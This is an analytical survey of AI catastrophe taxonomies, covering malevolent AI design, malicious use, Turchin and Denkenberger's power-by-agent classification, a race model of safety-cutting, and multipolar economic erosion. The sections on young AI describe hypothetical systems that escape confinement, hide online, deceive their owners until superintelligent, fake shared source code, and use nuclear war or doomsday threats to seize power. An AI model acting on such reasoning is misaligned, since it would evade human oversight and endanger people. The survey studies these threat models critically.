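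## Deliberate misuse and AI designed to do harm

In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, interference by an adversary is one of five ways an attempt to give an AI safe goals can fail. Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy, by contrast, mainly argues that the most important problem in AI safety is AI that people deliberately make malevolent.

The taxonomy sorts dangerous AIs by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment and by what made them dangerous. The cause can be a person's deliberate act, a mistake by a designer or user, something going wrong in the AI's surroundings, or changes the AI makes to itself. The first three causes are external and the last is internal. Two stages and four causes give eight cells, each with an example here.

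| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Engineers build a robot to kill every human it recognizes | A hacker reverses the goal of an AI that was meant to cure cancer, and it tries to cause as many cases as it can |
| By mistake | Programmers give an AI goals that take no account of human safety | An AI that reads its user's thoughts acts on a subconscious wish |
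| Environment | Astronomers extract a complete AI, hostile to humans, from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit of memory that kept an AI friendly |
| Independently | An AI that is improving itself develops goals of its own | A superhuman AI discards its built-in friendliness as an irrational bias |

The number of cells does not indicate how many serious dangers there are. Yampolskiy considered the cosmic ray highly unlikely and design mistakes probably the most discussed problem, yet each occupies one cell.

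### Cases that fit more than one cell

Yampolskiy acknowledged that people might introduce flaws both before and after deployment. For example, a careless designer might leave an AI open to retraining by anyone, and a criminal might later retrain it to do harm. This case belongs under both "by mistake, before deployment" and "on purpose, after deployment", but it is a single route. The route is conjunctive because the harm required both the designer's carelessness and the criminal's retraining.

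Self-improving AI poses a different difficulty because it may keep changing throughout its existence. Yampolskiy suggested instead dividing its history at the point where it surpasses human intelligence. He also wrote that most of the problems could fit in several categories, and that he had put each where it was most likely to occur.

Some of his choices are debatable. One of his examples of a design mistake is an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law, although that AI would do what its builders wanted. He adds that the Islamic State might see a Western AI that enforced liberal democracy as a mistake too. He also puts an unsafe AI that activists free from a laboratory under "after deployment", even though its developers never intended to deploy it.

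Later users of the scheme have disagreed about where to put ordinary misuse. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) sorted real incidents using a smaller version with two causes, "on purpose" and "by mistake". It put AI-generated disinformation under "on purpose, before deployment", along with a fraud in which a criminal cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained about $243,000. *The AI risk repository* instead uses fake news written with a language model as its example of "on purpose, after deployment". Aliman and colleagues acknowledged that some cases were hard to classify, partly because classification depends on who is judging.

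The disagreement arises partly because Yampolskiy never defined deployment, as *The AI risk repository* points out. The repository takes it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product. *Astra* (2026), another framework for classifying AI risks, adds a third stage called "usage", which includes disinformation people create with generative tools.

### Malevolent design as the worst case

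Yampolskiy ranks malevolent design first because a malicious designer can include every other kind of fault. Such a designer can give an AI harmful goals and also leave in all the flaws that a careful designer would try to remove. The worst AI a malicious designer could build is therefore at least as bad as the worst one a careless designer could build.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom's AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device kills everyone even though its builders meant no harm, so malice could make the outcome worse only by adding something like deliberate torture. Many malicious designers would also want to avoid most of the faults. A dictator who wants to rule the world needs an AI that obeys, so he has the same trouble specifying its goals as a well-meaning programmer, and only someone who wants destruction for its own sake can ignore that problem.

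Yampolskiy also used malevolent design to answer critics of AI safety research, who had argued that the supposed dangers were side effects of particular ways of building AI and might never appear. He replied that this criticism does not apply to an AI that is dangerous by design, because it is built to do harm.

The reply succeeds against that objection, since it removes the need to show that well-meaning designers would fail. But it doesn't show that anyone could build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A designer who wants a catastrophe will neither try to make the AI's goals safe nor confine it, so if nobody else steps in, two of the six main conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree become certain. The other four must still hold, including that a takeoff to superintelligence is possible. With those four still at 50% each, the chance of catastrophe rises from 1.6% to about 6%.

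Yampolskiy gave much less reason to think that malevolent design is likely. Yampolskiy's popular article *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* says that deliberate acts, design mistakes and environmental causes are all much more likely than a spontaneous robot rebellion, but not which of the three is most likely. The article calls malevolent design the most dangerous because such design can include the other problems and will "probably have the direst consequences".

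Malicious projects can be more dangerous individually than well-meaning ones but account for less of the total risk because they are rarer. Suppose 1% of the projects able to build a powerful AI are malicious and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while each well-meaning project has a 0.2% chance. Each malicious project is then 50 times as dangerous. But a project picked at random has about a 0.2% chance of being a well-meaning one that causes a catastrophe, and a 0.1% chance of being a malicious one that does.

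Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) predicted in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that both accidental failures and malevolent incidents would become more common and more severe as AI became more capable. Their evidence was a timeline of 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from the last two years of that period. However, they excluded failures caused by hacking or other intentional acts, so the timeline is not evidence of a trend in malevolent incidents. Even for accidents, the increase may partly reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage.

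The claim that malevolent design is the hardest kind to defend against is more convincing, because a safety technique helps only if designers choose to use it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concluded that a safety mechanism does not count as working unless it can resist malevolent people. Yampolskiy thought that little could be done once AIs were widespread, and that even a benevolent superintelligence might arrive too late to stop a malevolent one. He wanted governments to criminalize deliberately creating malevolent AI.

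Other writers have paid little attention to malevolent design. Of the risks that *The AI risk repository* collected from 74 documents, only 2% involve people who intend the outcome and act before deployment. Another 18% involve people who intend the outcome and act after deployment, which is the most common combination of cause, intent and timing. These figures reflect how often documents mention a risk, and the repository did not assess likelihood or severity.

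### Who might build a malevolent AI

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) listed eleven kinds of people and organizations that might create a harmful AI. Armed forces, governments, corporations and would-be world rulers might want power. Hackers might want information or money, and criminals might want an AI that takes the blame for their crimes. Doomsday cults might want to end the world, psychopaths might want to be remembered, and some depressed people might want to die. An unethical safety researcher might create a dangerous AI to justify more funding. The remaining group is people who ignore precautions because they want to prove that AI is safe. This group intends no harm, so it fits better under "by mistake".

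They gave no estimate of how many people in these groups would try. The groups with the most money, such as armies and corporations, also have the most to lose from a global catastrophe. A doomsday cult might welcome one, but is unlikely to have the resources of a leading AI laboratory.

That protection would weaken if powerful AI became a product that anyone could obtain. Yampolskiy had already expected off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" design. Pistono and Yampolskiy connected this idea to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. If the thesis is right, a cult would only need access to a superintelligence that accepted its goals and wouldn't have to develop one itself.

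Pistono and Yampolskiy discussed two conditions that would favor a malicious project, one of which is a lack of oversight. They imagined a board of experts that would review research proposals and decide which might lead to AGI. They thought the board would be very unlikely to stop such research but likely to slow it. Public confusion about the danger might delay the board's creation. A single country that did not take part could also host the work that the others had banned, so the proposal is what Yudkowsky called a unanimous strategy, which fails unless everyone cooperates.

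The other condition is secrecy. Outsiders cannot inspect proprietary software, and a malicious group could hide behind trade secrets or national security. Pistono and Yampolskiy therefore favored open-source code, though they admitted that it might also let people with little technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one. They thought openness was arguably still better, because historically more people have tried to fix software than to cause damage with it. This argument is less reassuring if a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe, even when far more people are trying to help.

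They described both conditions as mistakes that could also lead well-meaning developers to produce a dangerous AI. Deliberate and accidental routes therefore share some causes, which matters for overdetermination. Good oversight could make both routes less likely, and a secretive race to build AGI could make both more likely.

The paper's subtitle, *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, raises the question of whether anyone should publish such work. Pistono and Yampolskiy compared publishing it to computer security research, where researchers publish weaknesses so that others can repair them. They said they had withheld details that would help malicious people, were not obvious, and could not be fixed quickly. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before releasing any problematic code.

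### Malicious use over a five-year horizon

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined deliberate harm without assuming superintelligence. The report grew out of a two-day workshop of specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, held in Oxford in February 2017. Participants discussed threats first and then possible defenses. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. The report's 26 authors, including Yampolskiy, acknowledged that they still disagreed about many things.

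"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covers only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. It is also limited to uses intended to undermine someone else's security, which excludes accidents, mass unemployment, and races in which developers neglect safety to get ahead. Most of the harms it describes would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

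The report divides threats into three domains. Digital security covers attacks on computers and their users, such as automated fraud. Physical security covers attacks with drones, robots and vehicles. Political security covers surveillance, propaganda and faked videos, where the attacker may be a government acting against its own citizens.

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper. Suppose a scam tailored to one person costs a criminal $200 in labor and brings in $50 on average. If AI reduces the cost to $5, the scam becomes profitable, and the criminal can repeat it against thousands of people. AI might also make people more willing to attack, because someone who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be present or look at the victim, and may be harder to identify.

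AI would also introduce new threats. Some would involve tasks that people cannot do, such as choosing the path of every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit weaknesses in the defenders' AI systems. For example, a self-driving car might misread a slightly altered road sign that a human driver would recognize at once.

The third change is that typical attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI. AI would reduce criminals' need to choose between crude attacks on many people and careful attacks on a few.

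The report makes four main recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers.
- AI researchers should take possible misuse into account when they choose and publish their work.
- The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. One example is "red teaming", in which an organization asks experts to attack its own systems to find their weaknesses.
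- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

The second recommendation led Brundage and colleagues to a more cautious view of openness than Pistono and Yampolskiy's. They recognized its benefits but suggested that researchers might assess the risks of some results before publishing them, or share them only with trusted organizations. Pistono and Yampolskiy had worried mainly about a secret project, and Brundage and colleagues more about attackers using other people's published work, so a policy that reduces one danger may increase the other.

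Brundage and colleagues expected malicious use of AI to grow along with other uses, but didn't predict whether attackers or defenders would win. They thought it would be harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers from intrusion. Governments and large corporations have the most to lose and would probably adopt defenses early, so Brundage and colleagues considered the largest attacks, such as those on facilities for weapons of mass destruction, the least likely. Individuals, small businesses and poorer countries would be more exposed, and might face a continuous series of small and medium attacks.

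This is some evidence against treating the worst kind of deliberate harm as the most probable, but it applies to a period in which both attackers and defenders still need human help. In their conclusion, Brundage and colleagues briefly considered more capable systems. They thought people might give these systems dangerous goals, by hacking them or building them from scratch, and that the systems might then do damage on an unprecedented scale.

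### Misuse, malevolent design and corruption

Hacking an AI, building a malevolent one, and using an ordinary AI for a harmful purpose are different acts that call for different defenses.

| Kind of harm | What the person does | Example | Possible defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a general tool | Uses a working AI for a harmful purpose | A criminal imitates an executive's voice | Limits on access and monitoring of use |
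| Malevolent design | Builds an AI to do harm | Engineers build a robot to kill every human it recognizes | Oversight of developers |
| Corruption after release | Makes a safe AI dangerous | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical AI | Protection against tampering |

Yampolskiy's cell for deliberate harm after deployment includes both misuse, such as a person ordering an AI to do something illegal, and corruption, such as a hacker changing the AI's goals. An AI that follows its user's instructions perfectly can still be misused, and more obedience could make misuse easier. Corruption makes an AI act against the wishes of its legitimate owner, who therefore has good reason to pay for protection. The people in charge of a malevolent project don't want any protection.

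Even if researchers learned to prevent every accidental error in an AI's goals, all three kinds of deliberate harm would remain possible. This supports the disjunctive argument, although each would need a sufficiently powerful AI to cause a large-scale catastrophe.

Some cases are hard to classify. An employee who sabotages an AI during development corrupts it before release, and the defense is much the same as against an outside hacker. A person who downloads a published AI and retrains it to do harm starts by corrupting a safe system but in effect designs a new one. The original developers can't repair that copy or cut off access to it.

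## Sorting catastrophes by the AI's power and by who causes them

Yampolskiy's taxonomy recorded when an AI became dangerous, but not how powerful it was at the time. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification, published in *AI & Society* in May 2018, sorts catastrophes by the AI's power and by the agent responsible. It is the widest of the early catalogues, with entries ranging from accidents in power grids to an attack by an alien AI.

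Sorting catastrophes by the AI's power helps people estimate how long they have to prepare, since AI will probably become more powerful over time. Knowing who would cause a catastrophe helps them decide whether to aim prevention at scientists, governments, society as a whole, or the AI itself.

The first axis has three levels. *Narrow AI* covers systems from the game-playing programs of the time to "robotic brains" that could control drones and household robots. *Young AI* is more capable than most humans but not yet superintelligent. It may begin to improve itself, turn against its creators, spend time in confinement, and then hide on the internet. *Mature AI* has taken over the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy. The dates for these levels are too uncertain to help much with planning. Turchin and Denkenberger relied on a 2017 survey in which researchers estimated a 50% chance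 of human-level AI by 2061, although about 10% of them expected it as early as 2023.

The second axis builds on an existing distinction between error and terror, where terror means a deliberate attempt to kill everyone. It adds people who accept a small risk of disaster for personal gain, such as a scientist who hopes that a dangerous experiment will bring fame. Each may think the gamble reasonable without considering how many others are taking similar gambles, and the small risks add up, as in Yudkowsky's card deck. The axis also adds disasters that arise from the interaction of several agents and disasters that no agent causes.

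The full table divides power into eight stages and agency into ten kinds, and 26 of its 80 cells contain examples. In this reduced version, the AI row covers AIs that malfunction, have harmful goals, or serve malicious people.

| Agent responsible | Narrow AI | Young AI | Mature AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Someone sends a robot army the wrong command | | |
| Human malice | Attackers release swarms of killer drones | | |
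| Calculated risk-taking | Companies adopt untested AI early | | |
| The AI | Ransomware improves itself | An AI causes a catastrophe in order to escape | An AI turns everything into paperclips |
| Several agents | An economy runs on without humans | Robots replace humans | Two AIs fight a cold war |
| No agent | AI helps to create a super-addictive drug | Simulations without feelings replace humans | An AI ignores humanity |

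People may still make mistakes above the first level, even though the human rows are empty there. Turchin and Denkenberger classify an AI that a hacker built to torture everyone under the relationship between AI and humans, not under human malice.

They acknowledged that most accidents combine several errors, but thought most also have one main contributor, which prevention should target. Their own example shows how hard it is to pick one. They first used a self-driving Uber's crash to illustrate human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road. A few paragraphs later, they used it to argue for better programming, because the car should have recognized pedestrians. If either an alert driver or a better program would have prevented the crash, the two failures belong under an AND gate, and neither is the main contributor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for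 Catastrophic AI Risks* calls the sorting of risks in this literature "fairly subjective".

### Young AI

The new stage in the classification is young AI. A young AI is already improving itself, but its owners can still switch it off and other AIs can still overtake it, so it has to act quickly. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had expected the first self-improving AI to outgrow its rivals so fast that an intermediate stage would hardly matter.

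This pressure affects the AI's behavior more than its final goal does. Suppose one AI wants to make paperclips, another wants to maximize smiles, and a third wants to benefit humanity. Each must survive, gather resources and defeat its rivals before it can do much about its goal, so Turchin and Denkenberger expected all three to behave almost the same way at this stage. The benevolent AI might choose a less harmful way to gain power, but only if this didn't put its success at risk.

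Turchin and Denkenberger argue in a companion chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, that a young AI would also tend to use crude methods, because a simple and brutal plan takes less computation than an elegant one. It might provoke a nuclear war, make a fairly simple bioweapon, or release a virus that takes control of robots. It might do so to remove the threat from humans, to stop other teams from building rivals, or just to make the world easier to predict. An AI that could build its own nanomachines could probably take over without killing anyone. On this account, a takeover becomes less violent as the AI becomes more capable, which is nearly the reverse of Bostrom's warning that smarter AIs are more dangerous.

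Even a benevolent AI might threaten everyone with a doomsday weapon. If it values winning at 1,000 and human extinction at −10, a threat that leads to extinction 99% of the time is still worth 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 10, or +0.1. An AI that makes decisions this way will accept almost any risk of extinction if it values the future it hopes to create highly enough.

Turchin and Denkenberger expected AI failures to be most probable and most serious between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of AIs gains global power, though they gave no figures. They expected the danger to decline afterwards because a mature AI is unlikely to halt, but that reason doesn't apply to the paperclip maximizer, which their table places at the mature stage.

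Another of their arguments weakens the case that AI is most dangerous when it is young. An escaped AI has to hide, which favors a small, agile program, but it also has to improve itself, which takes a larger program and a long time. An AI that cooperates with its owners doesn't have to hide from or fight them, so Turchin and Denkenberger thought it would advance faster. It could then put off any betrayal until it was superintelligent, and would never go through the desperate stage. They expected the owners to be military, which brings a different danger, because the owners would want to use the AI against other people.

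A young AI that caused a global catastrophe would also need its own energy source and a safe location, as the companion chapter acknowledges. If it still depended on human power stations, it would have the reason for restraint that Sotala described.

### The seven-day estimate

How quickly a young AI must act depends on how close its rivals are. Turchin and Denkenberger assumed that about 100 teams were trying to build AGI and that their dates of success would be spread evenly over two years, so one team would succeed about every seven days.

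They thought that seven days might be too short for the first AI to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have to test each new version of itself. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives further reasons to expect delay, including diminishing returns from better hardware, learning and code. If the first AI needed longer than seven days, several AIs would take off at once.

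Random dates make little difference, as long as every day in the two years is equally likely. The median gap between the first two teams is then about five days, and the chance that the leader is more than 30 days ahead is about 1.5%.

But the result changes greatly if the dates cluster. Suppose they follow a bell curve, with an average of two years between the first team and the last. Teams near the middle would succeed less than four days apart. The first team's lead over the second, which a decisive advantage depends on, would average about seven weeks, because few teams finish unusually early.

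The estimate also assumes that all 100 teams are equally likely to succeed. Turchin and Denkenberger counted about ten main players, such as Google, among a much larger number of small groups and individuals. If only those ten could succeed, an even spread would put them about 73 days apart, or about eight months apart if only three could. A similar calculation in the companion chapter uses 1,000 teams and one year, which gives about eight hours, though according to the chapter most of those teams were working on narrow AI. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 20, and neither uses evidence about how quickly a particular team is progressing.

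The speed of takeoff determines whether a lead is long enough. If takeoff lasts three weeks, two more teams succeed before it ends under the even spread, but the leader would probably still have no rival by then under the bell curve. If takeoff lasts six months, several AIs would overlap in either case.

A better argument for several takeoffs is that when one team launches its AI, a competitor that finds out may launch its own before it is ready, which could reduce a lead of weeks to days. This argument doesn't need an even spread, but it does require the competitor's AI to be nearly finished. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that Bell and Gray filed their telephone patents within two hours of each other, but one famous near-tie is weak evidence of how often such races are close.

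### Some unusual entries

The classification includes world domination even at the level of narrow AI. The secret service of a nuclear superpower might use AI to plan its strategy, treating world politics like a board game, or to analyze huge amounts of data about society. This route is simpler than an AI's escape because the state already has weapons, spies and money, and the AI only has to help it use them. According to the companion chapter, skill at games with fixed rules might not be enough, because many victors in past wars broke the established rules of war. A state that succeeded might unite the world by force, promising to prevent other disasters, and become a global dictatorship.

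In another entry, an automated economy stops needing people and continues without purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger describe it as a kind of superintelligence that market forces create, with no single AI in charge. They compare humans to a species that loses its habitat to competitors, which they consider a bigger threat than predators. A smaller version starts with ransomware, a program that locks people's files and demands payment. If the program could keep the money in cryptocurrency, it might pay people to spread it and give it new abilities.

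Two benevolent AIs could also go to war. One might want to protect people's freedom to make their own moral choices, while the other might want to build a paradise for everyone, whether or not they agreed. People might do well under either AI alone. The AIs could try to build trust by sharing their source code, but either could fake it. If they could not prove that they would cooperate, both would have to arm. Because both value human life, each could threaten to harm people unless the other gave way. Aligning every AI with human values would therefore not prevent such a war, though having only one AI would.

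The last group of entries concerns an AI that stops working after the world has come to depend on it. Power supplies, brain implants and defenses against other AIs might all fail, and armed drones might keep operating without supervision. The AI might stop because of an ordinary bug or because it has finished its task.

It might also stop for philosophical reasons. *A Map*, the 2015 draft that Turchin later developed into the classification, describes a paperclip maximizer concluding that everything possible already exists. If so, the number of paperclips is infinite and nothing can change it, so the AI has no reason to continue. *A Map* calls this argument simplistic and says that someone could disprove it.

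Turchin and Denkenberger also cite Alan Turing's halting problem to claim that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. That overstates Turing's result, which is that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. People can still prove that many particular programs will or will not halt. Turchin and Denkenberger thought late halting was improbable.

Caution about AI would make one of the routes more dangerous. If fear of superintelligence delayed it for decades, humanity might have no adequate way to control engineered viruses, which thousands of amateur biologists might by then be able to make. Calling this an AI risk stretches the term, since AI would only have failed to prevent the disaster. But it means that a ban on AI, which would close most of the other routes, would not protect people from everything on the list.

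### Orphaned and unlisted risks

Turchin and Denkenberger call a risk "orphaned" if earlier writers mentioned it but current researchers no longer discuss it. They suggest that some risks become unfashionable and others are lost in disputes between rival groups. They think both sides of the public debate have neglected viruses equipped with narrow AI. Such a virus might write convincing emails and adapt to many kinds of machine. They think an attack on one kind of system would probably not cause extinction, but many viruses at once, or one that could infect almost everything, might cause a global catastrophe. Methods for aligning a superintelligence would not help against such viruses.

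Later work paid more attention to the danger from narrow AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines indirect routes from narrow AI to existential catastrophe without assuming that anyone builds AGI.

Neglect is a reason to re-examine a risk, but not evidence that the risk is serious, because researchers also drop ideas that turn out to be wrong. The classification includes a world in which everyone has become a digital copy with no inner experience, but Turchin and Denkenberger note that many philosophers think such copies are impossible.

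The length of their list is weak evidence of unlisted risks, because it depends on how finely they divided the entries. The overlap between independent lists would be more informative. Suppose one researcher lists 40 routes and another lists 30, with 20 in common. If every route is equally easy to think of, the method biologists use to count fish in a lake gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The two lists contain 50 different routes, so about ten are missing from both. If the lists had only six routes in common, the estimated total would be 200.

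The early cataloguers read one another's work, so their lists probably overlap more than independent ones would, and the method would underestimate how much they missed. *A Map* reports that earlier maps in the same series almost doubled in content after publication, which is some direct evidence of gaps. Turchin and Denkenberger also deliberately left out of their classification some items that might give terrorists ideas. None of this shows that the missing risks are serious.

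### A list without weights

The table gives a wrong command to a robot army the same space as an attack by an alien AI. Turchin and Denkenberger included both because researchers must list the plausible hypotheses before they can compare them. In the text, they consider killer drones unlikely to cause a global catastrophe by themselves, and think an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers had supposed. The table omits these rough judgments, so a reader of the table alone cannot tell which entries Turchin and Denkenberger took most seriously.

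Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates each scenario separately for likelihood and severity, and illustrates it with a short story. These ratings are guesses, but readers can dispute them. A single number may be too simple. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that each class of AI catastrophe may have its own range of possible losses, and that nobody knows how likely the most extreme losses are. For example, two routes could be equally likely to cause some harm, but only one might have a real chance of killing billions.

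The classification doesn't weight its catastrophes by likelihood, which matters when other people use it. In *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, an article for policymakers in New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson (2020) cite the wrong command to a robot army as one of the catastrophic risks in the classification. They then argue that autonomous weapons might run amok even without one, and compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 9% off a US stock index in 30 minutes. The comparison makes a sudden failure easier to imagine but doesn't show how likely such a failure is to kill people on a global scale.

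## Competition between many AIs and slow erosion of human control

Turchin and Denkenberger's table has one row for disasters that several agents cause together and another for disasters that no agent causes. Other catalogues often combine the two. In Bostrom's "whimper" scenario, for example, competition among uploads erodes value so gradually that nobody ever decides to give it up.

Rivalry causes harm when each party does something dangerous to avoid losing to the others. Two laboratories might both skip a month of safety tests, although each would have preferred that neither did. The harm can be sudden, and it would not happen with only one laboratory.

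Erosion is a series of small changes that each seem reasonable but together leave people unable to run their own affairs. It can happen without competition. For example, a national police force, which has no competitors, might let software choose its methods and reward the software for reducing reported crime. The software might then learn to discourage people from reporting crimes. The two kinds of harm overlap if competition drives the small changes, as when a company hands decisions to an AI because its competitors have done so.

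### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

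A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly less safe, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has reason to make the cut, and so does its rival. Both keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, at a safety level of 0.5.

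The first AI then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Complete safety would have been worth 0.5 to each team instead of 0.25, but neither team can achieve it alone.

The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
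| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity reduces the risk in every column. Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk because it shows a team how much safety it can keep and still stay ahead. When enmity is 1 and every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team. Two teams are on average a third of a point apart, so the average risk is 67%. With five teams, the average gap between the top two is a sixth of a point, so the risk is 83%.

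According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about one another's capabilities. In the third row of the table, however, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when teams that knew only their own capability also learn their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues still find that the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. This finding counts against the openness that Pistono and Yampolskiy recommended, but secrecy also makes it harder for teams to build trust and so reduce their enmity.

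In Yudkowsky's card deck, each new AI is another chance of disaster, but in the race model only the first AI counts, and extra teams usually add risk by making the winner less careful. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. If µ is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and five teams are rarely all weak.

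These percentages are not forecasts. They depend on the model's assumption that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If it did so only 10% of the time, the two teams in the first example would drop all their precautions, but the risk would still be only 10%. Readers raised other objections in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One reader pointed out that some precautions may also make an AI work better, which would give teams a selfish reason to take them. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

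### Multipolar scenarios

The race model ends when the first AI appears. In his 2014 book, Bostrom also considered *multipolar scenarios*, in which no single agent takes over the world. Katja Grace summarized this part of the book for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 17* (2015). A multipolar world might arise by itself, or people might create one on purpose because they think it is safer.

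Bostrom examined a world where cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strong. Wages fall to about the cost of the substitute. If an AI can do an accountant's work for $2 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a human accountant more, even if nobody can live on that. Owners of capital receive all the income and become very rich, while everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

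Redistribution might not last if digital minds can claim a share. A thousand uploads that doubled in number every week would outnumber today's human population in less than six months, and no economy could grow fast enough to support them. Bostrom thought requiring parents to provide for their offspring from their own wealth could prevent this.

None of these steps requires an AI with faulty goals, but they do require machines to replace workers. So far, machines have mostly made workers more productive. Grace's summary quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected that machines would always complement some kind of human work. He thought people who worked well with machines would grow rich and employ others as coaches, companions and personal servants. Grace replied that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs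 to run. Cowen's prediction therefore depends on customers continuing to prefer a human.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought a world of many AIs was the most likely outcome and saw it more as an economic transition than a disaster. In MIT Technology Review's *Human legacies when robots rule the earth*, he argues that jobs require vastly different amounts of computing power, so machines have displaced workers at a modest and fairly steady rate even though computers have improved exponentially. For example, if each doubling of computer power lets machines do another 2% of jobs, and power doubles every two years, machines take over 1% of jobs a year. Robots might eventually do almost all the work, but their world could develop gradually from the human one.

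Hanson also draws on economic history, in which most innovation has come in small steps across many industries and places, and even the largest advances have benefited most of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI would suddenly outgrow everyone else. It is weaker evidence that people would keep their share once AIs did the work, because past technologies still needed human workers.

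A multipolar world might also be temporary. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* argues that if a single AI could take over, having several AIs would do little to stop one from doing so later and would make it harder to give AIs safe goals.

### From evolution to an economy without people

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) developed the argument behind Bostrom's whimper in two scenarios. In the first, uploads buy services to replace parts of their minds. An upload that does its accounts once a year has little reason to know arithmetic when it can rent an arithmetic module. Later it rents a language module, and finally an executive module that makes its decisions. Uploads that keep their whole minds are less efficient and are outcompeted. The result could be a rich and complex society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody would benefit from the wealth.

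In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but the hobbyists have lost out and only dull, repetitive work remains.

Play and art can show off an individual's qualities, as a peacock's tail does, but Bostrom doubted that this would preserve them. Minds that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could verify their qualities more easily, just as lenders today look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. One of Grace's readers objected that people could already court each other with auditors' certificates but don't.

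Secure property rights would not be enough to preserve the hobbyists' share of wealth. Suppose they own 90% of all wealth, which grows by 2% a year, while their competitors' 10% grows by 5%. After 200 years, the hobbyists are about 52 times as rich but own less than 3% of the total. Bostrom still counted this as a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

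He did not claim that either scenario was likely. His aim was to weaken the belief that evolution naturally leads to better things.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) extended the argument to ordinary institutions. He described "multipolar traps", in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing some other value. For example, a factory that stops cleaning the waste it releases into a river can undercut its rivals. Once they all do the same, none has an advantage and the river is dirty. Alexander's remedy was a "Gardener", a power that would act for human values, much like Bostrom's singleton.

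*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume people are completely selfish, when the outcome would change if they were even 95% selfish instead. This objection is fair as long as people make the decisions. A factory owner might accept slightly lower profit to keep the river clean, but software that maximizes profit would not.

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the executive with machines, each time for good business reasons. An automated fund then buys its shares, and the company starts selling batteries for trucks that carry materials between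 other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

Alexander himself raised the serious objection that the whole chain of companies should still serve human demand, because the first companies must sell to people and later ones must sell either to people or to companies that do. He saw two ways the chain could stop serving that demand. First, two companies might accidentally form a closed loop, with one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to mine more steel. Two pricing programs had already formed a similar loop, reacting to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Second, a long chain might drift from its original purpose. If each of a hundred companies kept 99% of the previous company's purpose, only about 37% of the original would remain.

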